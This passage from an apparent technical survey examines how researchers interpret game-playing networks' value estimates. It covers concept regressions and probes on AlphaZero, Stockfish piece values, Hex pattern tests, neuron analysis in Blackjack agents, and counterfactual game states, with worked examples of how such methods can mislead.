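AlphaZero's network takes in the board, the preceding positions and details such as castling rights. It outputs a probability for each move and a value estimate V̂ between −1 and 1. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, with no discounting, so the state value is the probability that the player to move wins minus the probability that they lose. A value of 0.5 could mean equal numbers of wins and draws, or three wins for every loss. Training minimizes the squared difference between V̂ and the results of self-play games. During play, a tree search combines many of these estimates, but the regression uses the network's estimate before any search.

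The concepts come from Stockfish 8, a chess engine from 2016 whose programmers wrote its evaluation by hand. The engine scores different aspects of a position and adds up the scores. McGrath and colleagues used six of them:

| Concept | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Material | The pieces on the board, each with a preset value |
| Imbalance | Bonuses for certain combinations of pieces, such as two bishops |
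| Mobility | How many useful squares the pieces can move to |
| King safety | Attackers near the king and the pawns that shelter it |
| Threats | Attacks on the opponent's weak points |
| Space | How many squares in the centre are secure |

Each score is a difference between the two sides. Stockfish computes it once for the middlegame and once for the endgame, then blends the two results according to how much material is left.

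The definitions are specific. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on an early neural chess engine, explains that Stockfish's mobility score for a bishop leaves out squares that enemy pawns control, and its score for a queen leaves out squares that bishops, knights or rooks control. A network's evaluation could depend on mobility as players understand it without matching this score.

### The fitted model

The regression predicts the value estimate for a position s as

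f(s) = tanh(w·c(s) + b)

where c(s) lists the concept scores, w holds one weight for each, and b is a constant. The tanh function maps any number to one between −1 and 1. AlphaZero's own value output ends with the same function.

McGrath and colleagues took their positions from ChessBase, an archive of human games, and removed duplicates. They used 100,000 positions to fit the weights and kept 30,000 for testing. They divided each of the six Stockfish scores by its standard deviation, because the scores have very different ranges. A weight of 0.3 therefore means that raising a concept by one standard deviation adds 0.3 to the sum inside the tanh. This raises the prediction from 0 to 0.29 if the sum starts at 0, but only from 0.91 to 0.95 if the sum starts at 1.5 because the player is already winning.

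The weights minimize the average absolute error, |f(s) − V̂(s)|, because squared error systematically underestimated the weights of the pieces, according to the 2021 preprint. This is probably because some positions come from the middle of an exchange. Suppose the player to move is a knight ahead in ten positions. V̂ is 0.6 in nine of them and 0 in the tenth, where the opponent is about to take a knight back. The single prediction that minimizes squared error is the mean, 0.54, while the median, 0.6, minimizes absolute error.

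Saying that squared error "underestimates" the weights requires some idea of what they should be, and the obvious standard is the piece values in chess books. Agreement with those values is therefore slightly weaker evidence than if the loss had been fixed in advance. The effect is probably small, since Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, tried both losses on a later version of Stockfish, and squared error gave only slightly lower piece values.

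### Piece values recovered from AlphaZero

Beginners usually learn that a knight or a bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. To see whether AlphaZero values pieces similarly, McGrath and colleagues separately regressed its value estimate on just the differences between the two players' counts of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. They left out positions where all five differences were zero, and divided each regression weight by the pawn's. By step 128,000 of the million training steps, the results were close to the conventional values, on average across three training runs that started from different random network weights.

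Two years earlier, in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had fitted the same kind of formula to predict the final result of each game, rather than V̂, from the piece counts in its positions. They used 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself at one second per move, and repeated the calculation for variants of chess, training a new network for each. The table gives the value of each piece in pawns.

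| Rules | Queen | Rook | Bishop | Knight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 9.5 | 5.63 | 3.33 | 3.05 |
| No castling | 9.49 | 5.02 | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 8.96 | 4.76 | 3.13 | 2.95 |
| Pawns can always move two squares | 7.12 | 3.58 | 2.46 | 2.25 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 5.92 | 2.99 | 1.98 | 1.8 |

These numbers measure how strongly an extra piece is associated with winning when AlphaZero plays both sides, so they describe the true return. The regression by McGrath and colleagues describes the network's estimate of that return. Both give piece values close to the conventional ones in classical chess, so the pieces seem to have about the same weights, on average, in the network's estimates as in the results of its games.

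The variants show that the formula doesn't simply return the textbook values whatever the data. When pawns become more mobile, the other pieces lose value relative to a pawn, as a player would expect. Tomašev and colleagues still warn against treating their figures as a gold standard, because the games don't cover the full diversity of human play.

They used squared error, which suits game results better than absolute error does. A result can only be −1, 0 or 1. If one player has an extra knight and more than half the games from such positions are draws, the prediction with the smallest absolute error is exactly 0, even if that player wins all the other games.

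### When the concepts gain weight

McGrath and colleagues fitted the six Stockfish concepts to V̂ at successive points in training. The two versions of the paper agree that material comes first and that king safety, threats and mobility become important later, but not on every detail:

| Concept | 2021 preprint | McGrath and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Gains weight from 16,000 steps | Differs from zero at 2,000 steps |
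| King safety, threats, mobility | Gain weight from 32,000 steps | Differ from zero only after 8,000 steps, and grow substantially from 32,000 |
| Space | Late and small | Differs from zero at 2,000 steps |
| Imbalance | Slightly negative | Very small at 32,000 steps, then about zero |

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a start. The 2022 version tests whether the average weight over three training runs differs significantly from zero, and a weight can pass this test while it is still tiny. The change for imbalance is a reason not to interpret the signs of very small weights.

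Neither version states in its text how much of the variation in V̂ the six concepts explain. If the fitted formula predicts V̂ poorly, its weights describe only a small part of AlphaZero's evaluation.

The weights may also grow because AlphaZero's games change, rather than because the network learns a concept. V̂ is trained on AlphaZero's own recent games, so the value it estimates depends on how well AlphaZero plays at that stage. Early in training, both sides give pieces away, so being a knight ahead only weakly predicts who will win, and an accurate value estimate should give it little weight. As play improves, the same advantage decides more games, so some of the rise in the weight of material may come from V̂ accurately estimating the value of a lead in these later games.

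McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that concept-based methods show correlation, not causation. Yet they write that mobility "is progressively incorporated in AlphaZero's value head", the part of the network that outputs V̂. This wording implies that mobility drives V̂, which the regression can't establish.

### Kramnik's assessment of the games

Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the paper, provided some independent evidence. Before seeing the paper's other results, he compared versions of AlphaZero from four points in a single training run by studying games between them.

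The version of AlphaZero trained for 32,000 steps won all 100 of its games against the version trained for 16,000. Kramnik thought that the weaker version evaluated material only crudely and lost pieces in complicated exchanges, while the stronger one valued material soundly. The 64,000-step version then beat the 32,000-step version by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws. The main difference he saw was in king safety, as the weaker version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. King safety was also the theme of the last match, between the 64,000-step and 128,000-step versions, where the stronger version better judged which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended, and won with the extra material. The published score of that match, 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, adds up to 80 games instead of 100.

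The grandmaster's account matches the order in the regression well, with material first and king safety second. He judged king safety by whether attacks worked on the board, so his judgement doesn't depend on Stockfish's formula. But the moves in these games depended on the network's move probabilities and the search as well as on V̂. A grandmaster might also expect material to come before king safety, because people learn chess in that order. One expert's description of each match can support the claim that AlphaZero learned about attacks after 32,000 steps, but it can't confirm the size of any regression weight.

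### How an unused concept earns a weight

A concept can get a clearly positive weight even if the network does not use it. The following example uses a made-up network to show this. To keep the algebra short, it leaves out the tanh and uses ordinary least squares, which minimizes the squared error.

Suppose a network's value estimate is simply the true material balance m, with a variance of 1. The researcher doesn't have m but a slightly inaccurate score

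x = m + e

where e is random noise with a variance of 0.25. The researcher also has a mobility score u, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with m, because a player with more pieces usually has more moves. The noise is independent of both m and u.

The best weights satisfy two equations, one for each score. On the left are the variances and covariances of the two scores, and on the right is the covariance of each with V̂:

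1.25w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 1

0.6w₁ + w₂ = 0.6

The second equation gives w₂ = 0.6 − 0.6w₁. Substituting this into the first gives 0.89w₁ = 0.64, so w₁ is 0.72 and w₂ is 0.17. Material gets less than its true weight of 1, and mobility gets 0.17 even though the network doesn't use it.

Mobility receives weight because it helps correct the error in x. If the material score is high but mobility is low, the high score is more likely to be partly noise, so lowering the prediction makes it more accurate. These weights are exact for the whole population of positions, so a larger sample would not remove the error. If all the quantities follow a normal distribution, minimizing the absolute error gives the same weights.

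Testing on new positions does not reveal the problem either. Material alone accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in V̂, and adding mobility raises this to 82 per cent. Mobility does help to predict the estimate, but this does not show that the network computes anything from mobility.

The errors in a material score are systematic. Stockfish counts a queen at full value even if the opponent can take it on the next move, because the engine relies on its search to play out exchanges. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so it is more useful for its network to account for the capture directly. When McGrath and colleagues predicted Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's activations, all 12 extreme errors in White's favour came from positions where Black's queen could be taken.

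This suggests another possible explanation for the training curves. An early network might count pieces much as Stockfish does, and a later one might give less weight to those about to be lost. In the example, such a change is like raising the variance of e from 0 to 0.25, which raises mobility's weight from 0 to 0.17 even though the network doesn't use mobility. The regression would look much the same whether the weight came from mobility itself or from a better assessment of material, although it would be surprising if a program as strong as AlphaZero ignored mobility.

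### The choice of positions

The weights also depend on which positions the researcher includes. The next table repeats the calculation for the same imaginary network, changing only the correlation between mobility and material in the sample.

| Correlation of mobility with material | Weight of material | Weight of mobility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
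| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

In the last row, mobility appears more important than material, although V̂ still depends only on material. This correlation could easily differ between a collection of endgames and a collection of openings, so regressions on the two could give different weights even if the network evaluates both in the same way.

Dividing each concept's values by their standard deviation also makes its weight depend on the sample of positions as well as the network, even when the researcher measures every concept perfectly. Suppose each extra pawn of material adds 0.1 to the sum inside the tanh. In games between strong players, who seldom play on when far behind, the standard deviation of material might be 2 pawns, which gives a weight of 0.2. In beginners' games it might be 4 pawns, which gives a weight of 0.4. The scaled weight shows how much a concept contributes to differences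 between the positions in the sample, which is a reasonable thing to measure.

Pálsson and Björnsson fitted piece values to both the neural evaluation of Stockfish 14.1 and its older handwritten one. In both, the other pieces lost value relative to pawns as the game went on. This makes sense because one extra pawn often decides an endgame. A single set of piece values is therefore an average over the stages of the game, and a sample with more endgames would give lower values for the queen and the rooks.

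### The choice of concepts

McGrath and colleagues used six parts of Stockfish's evaluation and left out others, including the score for passed pawns, which are pawns that no enemy pawn can stop from reaching the far end of the board. If AlphaZero's value estimate depends on passed pawns, leaving them out will change the weights of any concepts that correlate with them. Suppose the estimate rises by 0.5 for each standard deviation of passed pawns, and space has a correlation of 0.4 with passed pawns and none with anything else the network uses. Space will then get a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, even if the network doesn't use it. If the correlation is −0.4, the weight will be −0.2, so a negative weight need not mean that the concept itself lowers the estimate.

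Pálsson and Björnsson regressed Stockfish's neural evaluation on 13 handwritten concepts, including passed pawns. They used 100,000 positions from data generated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. To rank the concepts, they used Shapley values to divide r², the share of variance the regression explains, among them. The handwritten evaluation is by definition the sum of the concepts, so it provides a comparison with a known answer.

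| Concept | Share for the neural evaluation | Share for the handwritten evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| All 13 concepts | 0.749 | 1.000 |

The "winnable" concept lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win despite extra material. It ranks second for the neural evaluation and passed pawns rank third, but the regression on AlphaZero included neither.

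The totals in the last row are sums of the published figures. The total for the handwritten evaluation is 1, as it should be. The total for the neural evaluation is 0.75, which should equal the regression's r², but Pálsson and Björnsson write that the concepts explain less than 50 per cent of the variation. The two figures can't describe the same regression. Under either figure, the handwritten concepts leave a substantial part of the neural evaluation unexplained, and a similar gap could exist for AlphaZero.

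Using Shapley values to divide r² among concepts doesn't solve the problem of unused concepts. In the example with noisy material, mobility explains 36 per cent of the variance on its own and adds 2 per cent when included after material. Its Shapley share is the average of the two, 19 per cent, while material gets 63 per cent. Almost a quarter of the explained variance therefore goes to a concept that the network doesn't use, for much the same reason that conditional removal gave half the credit to an ignored road sign.

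Mismeasurement can also hide a concept that the network does use. King safety, as scored by Stockfish, has a share of only 0.019 for the neural evaluation. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side was clearly ahead. They found that the neural evaluation generally assessed attacks better, while the handwritten one often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately. They conclude that the network evaluates king safety in its own, more effective way. Their evidence comes from inspecting selected positions, but the network may still depend heavily on king safety despite the low weight for Stockfish's formula.

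*Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) partly removes the dependence on handwritten scores. It has language models write chess features as short programs, then fits models that predict Stockfish's win probabilities from them. A better fit did not reliably lead to better play. Models whose features came from GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, were significantly worse when used to choose moves. This is likely because, as in Q-networks, values vary far more between states than between the actions in one state. A list of concepts can therefore account for most of the variation between states and still miss what makes one move better than another.

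Even a longer list of human concepts may leave out what is new in a network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* argues that studying the program through human knowledge limits what researchers can discover, and looks for concepts in AlphaZero without naming them in advance. Stockfish's handwritten concept scores are also becoming dated, since its developers removed them from the engine in 2023, but researchers still use them. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the Stockfish 8 set to Leela Chess Zero and measures how the moves that each layer favours would change the concept scores. This relates the concepts to the network's choice of moves rather than to its value estimate.

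### Changing the concept instead of observing it

A more direct way to value a piece is to remove it from the board and compare the engine's evaluation before and after. *PAWN* (2026) does this with Stockfish and reports average values of 3.29 pawns for a knight, 3.54 for a bishop, 3.77 for a rook and only 5.14 for a queen.

The paper suggests that the values for the rook and queen are low because recent versions of Stockfish scale their evaluation to the chances of winning. Once a player has lost a knight, further losses make less difference to the expected result. A calculation with the tanh formula supports this. If each pawn's worth of material adds 0.2 to the sum, then from a level position, losing a pawn changes the value by 0.20, a knight by 0.54, a rook by 0.76 and a queen by 0.95. Relative to the pawn, these are 1, 2.7, 3.9 and 4.8, even though the formula uses the conventional 1,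 3, 5 and 9. McGrath and colleagues avoid most of this compression by comparing the weights inside the tanh.

Removing a piece also changes more than the piece count. A player who loses a rook loses its mobility and its defence of neighbouring pieces, and the king may be left exposed. The change in evaluation combines all of these effects, whereas a weight in the six-concept regression is supposed to hold the other concepts fixed. The two estimates of a rook's value measure different things, so they can differ without either being wrong.

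To test mobility itself, a researcher would need pairs of legal positions that differ in mobility and in as little else as possible. *DeepChess* (2017) used hand-designed positions to check whether an evaluation network had learned about king safety, the bishop pair, mobility and passed pawns. For AlphaZero, the researcher could calculate all six Stockfish scores for both positions in each pair, use the fitted weights to predict the change in V̂, and compare the prediction with the network's actual change. In the example with noisy material, the regression predicts that raising mobility by one standard deviation and leaving everything else alone would raise V̂ by 0.17, but the network's output would not change. Since AlphaZero also takes in the preceding positions, the researcher would have to construct a matching history for each board.

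A second check would apply the whole method to an evaluation when we already know what determines it. A good candidate is a program that plays out all captures and then counts only the material left on the board. Stockfish's handwritten evaluation would be too easy a test, because the regression has exact measurements of every concept in it. Regressing the program's output on Stockfish's six scores for the original position would show how much weight the regression gives to threats, mobility and king safety when only the material left after the captures matters. If those weights were close to AlphaZero's, the regression would give no reason to think that AlphaZero's value estimate depends on anything more than that material.

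## Whether a network uses the concepts found in it

The value regressions in the previous section predict AlphaZero's output from concept scores without using the network's internal activations. Probes are trained on those activations, but they can detect information that later layers don't use.

### Probes at every layer of AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network passes the board through 20 blocks of layers, then produces separate outputs for moves and for the value estimate V̂. Each block outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 activations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for every concept at every block, and repeated this for many checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training). The concepts were Stockfish 8's scores and 116 simpler ones that the researchers programmed themselves, such as whether there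 is a fork or a pin.

For a concept c with numerical values, the probe's weights w and constant k minimize

average of (w·h(s) + k − c(s))² + λ(Σ|wᵢ| + |k|)

over positions from the same archive of human games as before, where h(s) is the list of activations. The λ term is a penalty that pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the layer. Without the penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights might assemble the concept itself from scattered information. McGrath and colleagues then measured r², here the share of the concept's variance that the probe predicts, on positions not used in the fit. They used the same human positions at every checkpoint, so a change in r² has to come from the network and not from a change in how AlphaZero plays.

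As one control, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. A concept is a function of the position, so the board already contains everything needed to compute it. The network's layers can't add information, but they can put it into a form that a weighted sum can read. The gain over the raw board therefore measures how much of the computation the network has done. As a second control, they trained probes to predict random numbers, to test whether the probes could fit arbitrary targets.

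In networks trained for 64,000 steps or more, probes predicted Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75 after ten blocks. Probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move became more accurate from block to block. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead even without a search. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, remained hard to predict throughout, perhaps because pawns are numerous and the penalty favors probes that use few squares.

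For threats, imbalance and the difference in piece counts, r² peaked at an early block of the trained network and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these concepts in intermediate steps and then discards them, or encodes them in a way that can't be recovered by a weighted sum. The early blocks may also make the information available without anything later using it. The curves look the same in all three cases. V̂ could still depend on material despite the fall, because, as the previous section suggested, a late block could carry a better assessment of material than Stockfish's count.

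The probe's largest errors support this. McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05 per cent of positions, about 15, for which the probe on the tenth block of the final network predicted Stockfish's total score worst. These include the 12 positions from the previous section in which Black's queen could be taken. This was the first combination of concept, block and checkpoint that they tried, so they had not searched for a striking example. In the 12 positions, the probe predicted a higher score for White than Stockfish's formula gave. The activations it reads therefore probably reflect AlphaZero's own evaluation, which takes the capture into account and correlates with Stockfish's score in most other positions. If so, the probe has an r² above 0.75 for a score that the network never computes.

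### A concept that the value estimate ignores

A network with two hidden units, a and b, is enough to separate what a probe can decode from what the output uses. Suppose

V̂ = tanh(a)

and b is always 1 when a player can capture the opponent's queen and 0 otherwise. A probe with a weight of 0 on a and 1 on b predicts the concept perfectly. Yet nothing that happens to b can change V̂. The network might still have a reason to compute b, since in a network like AlphaZero's the same layers also supply the move output.

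A test of use has to involve the part of the network after the probed layer. Call it F, so that V̂ = F(h), and let u = w/‖w‖ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The directional derivative is the rate at which V̂ changes when the activations move along u:

D(h) = ∇F(h)·u

In the example, the gradient of F is (1 − tanh²(a), 0) and u is (0, 1), so D is zero in every position. If the network instead computed V̂ = tanh(a − 0.5b), D would be −0.39 at a = 0.5 and b = 0. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues developed for classifiers, is based on the same derivative.

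A derivative of zero in one position doesn't prove that the network ignores the concept. Suppose V̂ = tanh(a − 2max(0, b − 0.5)). At a = 0.5 and b = 0, a small increase in b has no effect, but setting b to 1 lowers V̂ from 0.46 to −0.46. A researcher therefore also needs to test changes as large as those that occur in play. In a nearly won position, the tanh is almost flat, so every concept seems unimportant unless the researcher differentiates the sum inside the tanh.

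The probe can also give the wrong direction. Suppose two units both equal the concept, but V̂ depends on only one of them. The penalty Σ|wᵢ| is the same however the probe divides its weight between them, so the probe may put all of it on the unit that doesn't affect V̂. The derivative is then zero even though V̂ depends entirely on the concept.

The opposite error occurs when the unit that encodes the concept is noisy. Let V̂ = tanh(a) again, but let b equal the concept plus noise. With the same variances and correlation as in the previous section's example of noisy material, and without the penalty, the best probe again has a weight of 0.72 on b and 0.17 on a. Scaled to length 1, the probe's direction has a component of 0.23 along a. At a = 0, D is therefore 0.23 because the probe gives weight to a, which correlates with the concept, even though V̂ does not depend on b.

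McGrath and colleagues state this warning more generally: a probe can't distinguish a concept from a confounder, a different property that accompanies it even in new positions. The natural remedy is to change the board, but it is difficult to change one concept without changing another, as they show with a pinned queen. An enemy rook can capture the queen, which stands between the rook and her own king. Moving the queen to safety exposes the king to the rook, so "the queen can be captured" becomes false but "the king is in check" becomes true. Removing the rook avoids the check but changes the material.

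They also consider changing the activations that a probe reads the concept from. This would test whether the network uses the concept, but it might produce activations unlike any the later layers have received, which would make those layers' output meaningless. They did not run the experiment, so their work with probes does not measure how a concept affects V̂.

### Forced moves in Hex

Some researchers instead use a network's behaviour to test whether it uses a concept. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined probes with specially built positions in Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons. Black tries to connect the top and bottom edges, White tries to connect the left and right, and a draw is impossible. They studied an AlphaZero-style agent for a 9 × 9 board, saved at 21 points in training.

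The nine concepts are patterns that Hex players learn. In a bridge, two stones of one colour have two empty cells between them, each touching both stones. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and the stones connect. Larger patterns do the same over longer distances or link a stone to an edge. Players use other patterns to recognise where not to move. A dead cell, for instance, can't affect who wins, whichever colour fills it.

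For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards by placing the pattern somewhere and adding random enemy stones. The boards without the concept had the same stones, but the pattern's stones were scattered. The probes were used to distinguish the two kinds of board based on the activations of one layer.

Their control was stricter than using random targets. They moved every cell of the board to a new place, in the same way for all boards, and trained new probes on the network's activations for these boards. A rearranged board contains the same information, but its patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on real boards minus the control probe's accuracy on rearranged ones. For example, accuracies of 90 and 70 per cent give a selectivity of 20 points, and only those points can reflect what the network has learned about Hex.

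By this measure, the trained network encoded most of the patterns well. Probes worked best on the last layers for patterns that already connected to the edges and so decided the game, and on the middle layers for patterns that were only a step towards a later connection. The researchers suggest that the network needs decisive patterns close to its output because these patterns directly affect the next move, but did not test this.

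The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept, on which the agent wins if it gives the correct replies and loses otherwise. In the bridge tests, White fills one of the bridge's two cells and Black has to fill the other. By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win. It did worse on dead cells, where it still made pointless moves in a quarter of the tests.

An agent can pass such a test even if its network doesn't use the concept, because the full agent also searches ahead, and a short search can find a forced reply without the network recognizing the pattern. This seems to have happened, because the agent began to improve on the behavioural tests before the probes did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers the concepts first and the network learns them later, as it learns to predict the moves that the search chose. The researchers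 also acknowledge that an agent could pass the connecting tests with a simpler strategy, which is to block any chain that is about to win.

For their behavioural tests, Lovering and colleagues report the agent's moves but not V̂ on the test boards. V̂ contributes to the moves because the agent's search uses value estimates. The probes don't show whether V̂ depends on a pattern, since the probed layers feed both outputs. The researchers didn't change any activations, and they state that they did not run a counterfactual study.

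The same boards would make a good test of the critic with the search switched off. After White attacks the bridge, Black is to move and can win, so V̂ for Black should be close to its maximum. If Black moves elsewhere, White can break through, and V̂ for Black should be close to its minimum. Dead cells allow a cleaner comparison. If a board has a black stone in one dead cell and a white stone in another, swapping them changes neither the number of stones nor the winner under perfect play, so a critic that uses the concept of a dead cell should give both boards nearly the same value. The agent's tendency to fill dead cells doesn't show whether the critic uses the concept, because a player who is already winning may lose nothing by wasting a move.

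### Hiding a concept from Stockfish's value network

Stockfish's neural evaluation is better suited to the question about V̂, because it outputs only a value and so can't be using a concept to choose moves. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson trained linear probes on the network's input and on its first hidden layer. The probes decoded every concept more accurately from the hidden layer than from the input. Accuracy more than quadrupled for "winnable", the second most important concept in their regression, but hardly rose for space, one of the least important.

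They also found that the network could recognize forks and coming attacks without a search. McGrath and colleagues had linked AlphaZero's look-ahead to its training on moves, but a network without a move output can evidently learn something similar. The match between decoding and importance for "winnable" and space suggests that the network may use these concepts, but both measures are correlational, and the probes involved no intervention on the activations.

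In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson compared decoding with a more direct measure of importance. They retrained Stockfish's network without any of the training positions in which a chosen concept was true. Each retrained agent then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the positions. The table gives the loss in Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength. A loss of 31.6 points means scoring 45.5 per cent instead of 50.

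| Positions removed from training | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last loss is within the margin of error, which the researchers had expected because they chose that concept for its irrelevance. Probes on the normal network decoded the pair of bishops and the pair of knights almost equally well, but hiding the bishop pair reduced strength by twice as much as hiding the knight pair. For the less important concepts, probes did about as well on an untrained network. Such a network can hardly have learned what a concept is worth, but probes can still decode the concept because the activations preserve enough information about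 where the pieces are.

Across the six concepts, the accuracy of linear probes correlated with the loss in strength at 0.69, below the value of about 0.81 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level with six points. The fall in a probe's accuracy when the concept was missing from training was a better guide. It correlated with the loss in strength at 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for small neural networks used as probes. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network, a common control, did not help.

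Hiding a concept also changed the value estimate. Pálsson and Björnsson fitted piece values to the evaluations of each retrained network. The network that had never seen a one-sided queen valued the queen about half a pawn lower, and the one that had never seen a one-sided pair of bishops undervalued the second bishop. This measured effect on V̂ comes from changing what the network learned, so it does not show what the normal network computes from its activations in a given position. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that removing positions may also remove experience of other useful concepts that tend to occur in them.

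A second experiment shows that a failed probe can be as misleading as a successful one. A network learned to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then reconstruct it. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became worse at telling whether White had a queen, even though the network reconstructed the position almost perfectly. The 32 numbers had to contain that information, because the network used only them to reconstruct the position. A neural network probe was much better at detecting the queen. The fall in r² for material and threats in AlphaZero's later blocks could have the same cause, so it is weak evidence that the information is no longer there.

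### Single neurons and their weights

If a concept corresponds to one neuron in the last hidden layer, the network's weights show how that neuron affects the output. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such neurons in agents for Blackjack and for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They described each state by true-or-false concepts, such as "the dealer shows a 9", and searched for the combination of up to five concepts that best matched the states where a neuron was active. They measured the match by dividing the number of states where the neuron was active and the combination was true by the number where at least one of these held.

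In the Q-network for Blackjack, neuron 28 had a match of 0.92 with "the player's total is between 17 and 21". Its output weights were 0.371 for sticking (taking no more cards) and 0.157 for hitting (taking another). Both weights are positive, so the neuron raises both action values, but it raises the value of sticking more. Another neuron, active when the dealer shows a card from 7 to 10, had weights of −0.195 for sticking and −0.083 for hitting. It lowers both values, as expected when the dealer has a strong card, and lowers the value of sticking more.

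To test these descriptions, Jiang and colleagues edited the state. With a total of 20 against a dealer's 9, neuron 28 had an activation of 2.04 and the agent chose to stick. When they changed the total to 14, the activation fell to −1.03 and the agent chose to hit. In Lunar Lander, moving the craft from the right of the landing pad to the left switched off another neuron and made the agent fire a different engine. The researchers see this as proof that the concepts capture the network's decision-making logic.

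The edits support the labels, since the neurons responded as predicted, but the edits are poor evidence that these neurons caused the new actions. Changing the total from 20 to 14 affects every neuron that responds to the total, and any competent Blackjack player would then take a card, whatever neuron 28 contributed. Jiang and colleagues changed states and reported actions, but they did not change activations or give value estimates from before and after the edits.

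The published weights allow an estimate of such an intervention's effect for neuron 28. Each action value is a weighted sum of the activations in this neuron's layer. If the network sets negative activations to zero, as is common, neuron 28 contributes 2.04 × 0.371 = 0.76 to the value of sticking on 20 and 2.04 × 0.157 = 0.32 to the value of hitting. Switching the neuron off removes both amounts, so the state's value estimate, which is the larger of the two action values, falls by between 0.32 and 0.76. That is a large effect in a game where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so V̂ depends on this neuron, although the neuron matches its label only approximately.

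### Moving activations along a concept

A concept in a larger network may be spread over many neurons, and no one may have a name for it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) uses convex optimization to find vectors in AlphaZero's activations that represent new chess concepts. The researchers then taught such concepts to four top grandmasters. The fact that people can learn from a vector is good evidence that it captures something useful in chess, but it doesn't show that V̂ depends on the vector. Changing the activations along the vector could test that, as it does for a probe's direction.

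Removing a direction is the most obvious intervention, but it has known defects. Pálsson and Björnsson describe research on language models in which later layers partly recovered a property after researchers had projected it out of the activations, because projection removes only information that a weighted sum of the activations can extract. Other research found that removal guided by a probe also destroyed unrelated information that the task needed. In CoinRun, the agent could still avoid many buzzsaws after researchers edited its weights to remove the buzzsaw direction.

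A smaller change is to transfer one concept's component between two real positions. Choose legal positions that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible, with activations h₁ and h₂ at the layer in question. Then give the first position the second one's component along u:

h′ = h₁ + [(h₂ − h₁)·u]u

The share of the difference in V̂ that this transfer reproduces is

[F(h′) − F(h₁)] / [F(h₂) − F(h₁)]

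provided the two positions have different value estimates. The component along u now has a size that occurs in play, although its combination with the other activations may still be new to the later layers. Repeating the transfer along random directions would show how much V̂ reacts to such combinations in general.

In the two-unit network, suppose the first position has a = 0.2 and b = 0, and the second, where the queen can be captured, has a = 0.8 and b = 1. V̂ rises from 0.20 in the first position to 0.66 in the second, and a perfect probe detects that the concept has changed. Transferring only b from the second position into the first leaves V̂ at 0.20, a share of zero, while transferring only a reproduces the entire rise.

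## Generated game frames that change a value estimate

A search for a counterfactual state needs only a starting state and a change in the value estimate to look for. Unlike the transfer test in the previous section, it doesn't need two positions that differ in a concept the researcher has already chosen. For an Atari agent, the counterfactual state has to be a picture, so researchers train networks to generate game frames. The methods described here look for frames that change the agent's action, or for frames with unusually high or low Q-values. Neither kind explains a single value estimate, but both could be adapted to do so.

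### Defining a value counterfactual

Let s be the actual state and δ the smallest change in the estimate worth explaining. A value counterfactual is the state s′ that minimizes

d(s, s′), subject to |V̂(s′) − V̂(s)| ≥ δ and s′ ∈ R

where d measures distance and R is the set of states that count as realistic. This search returns whichever is nearer, a better state or a worse one. Running it separately for V̂(s′) ≥ V̂(s) + δ and V̂(s′) ≤ V̂(s) − δ gives one of each. The choice of δ matters because almost any change of pixels moves the estimate slightly, whereas an agent either changes its action or doesn't.

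Strict conditions are hard to impose on a neural network, so many methods minimize a sum instead. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, review a loss that Wachter and colleagues proposed for supervised learning. For a critic it becomes

λ[V̂(s′) − y]² + d(s, s′)

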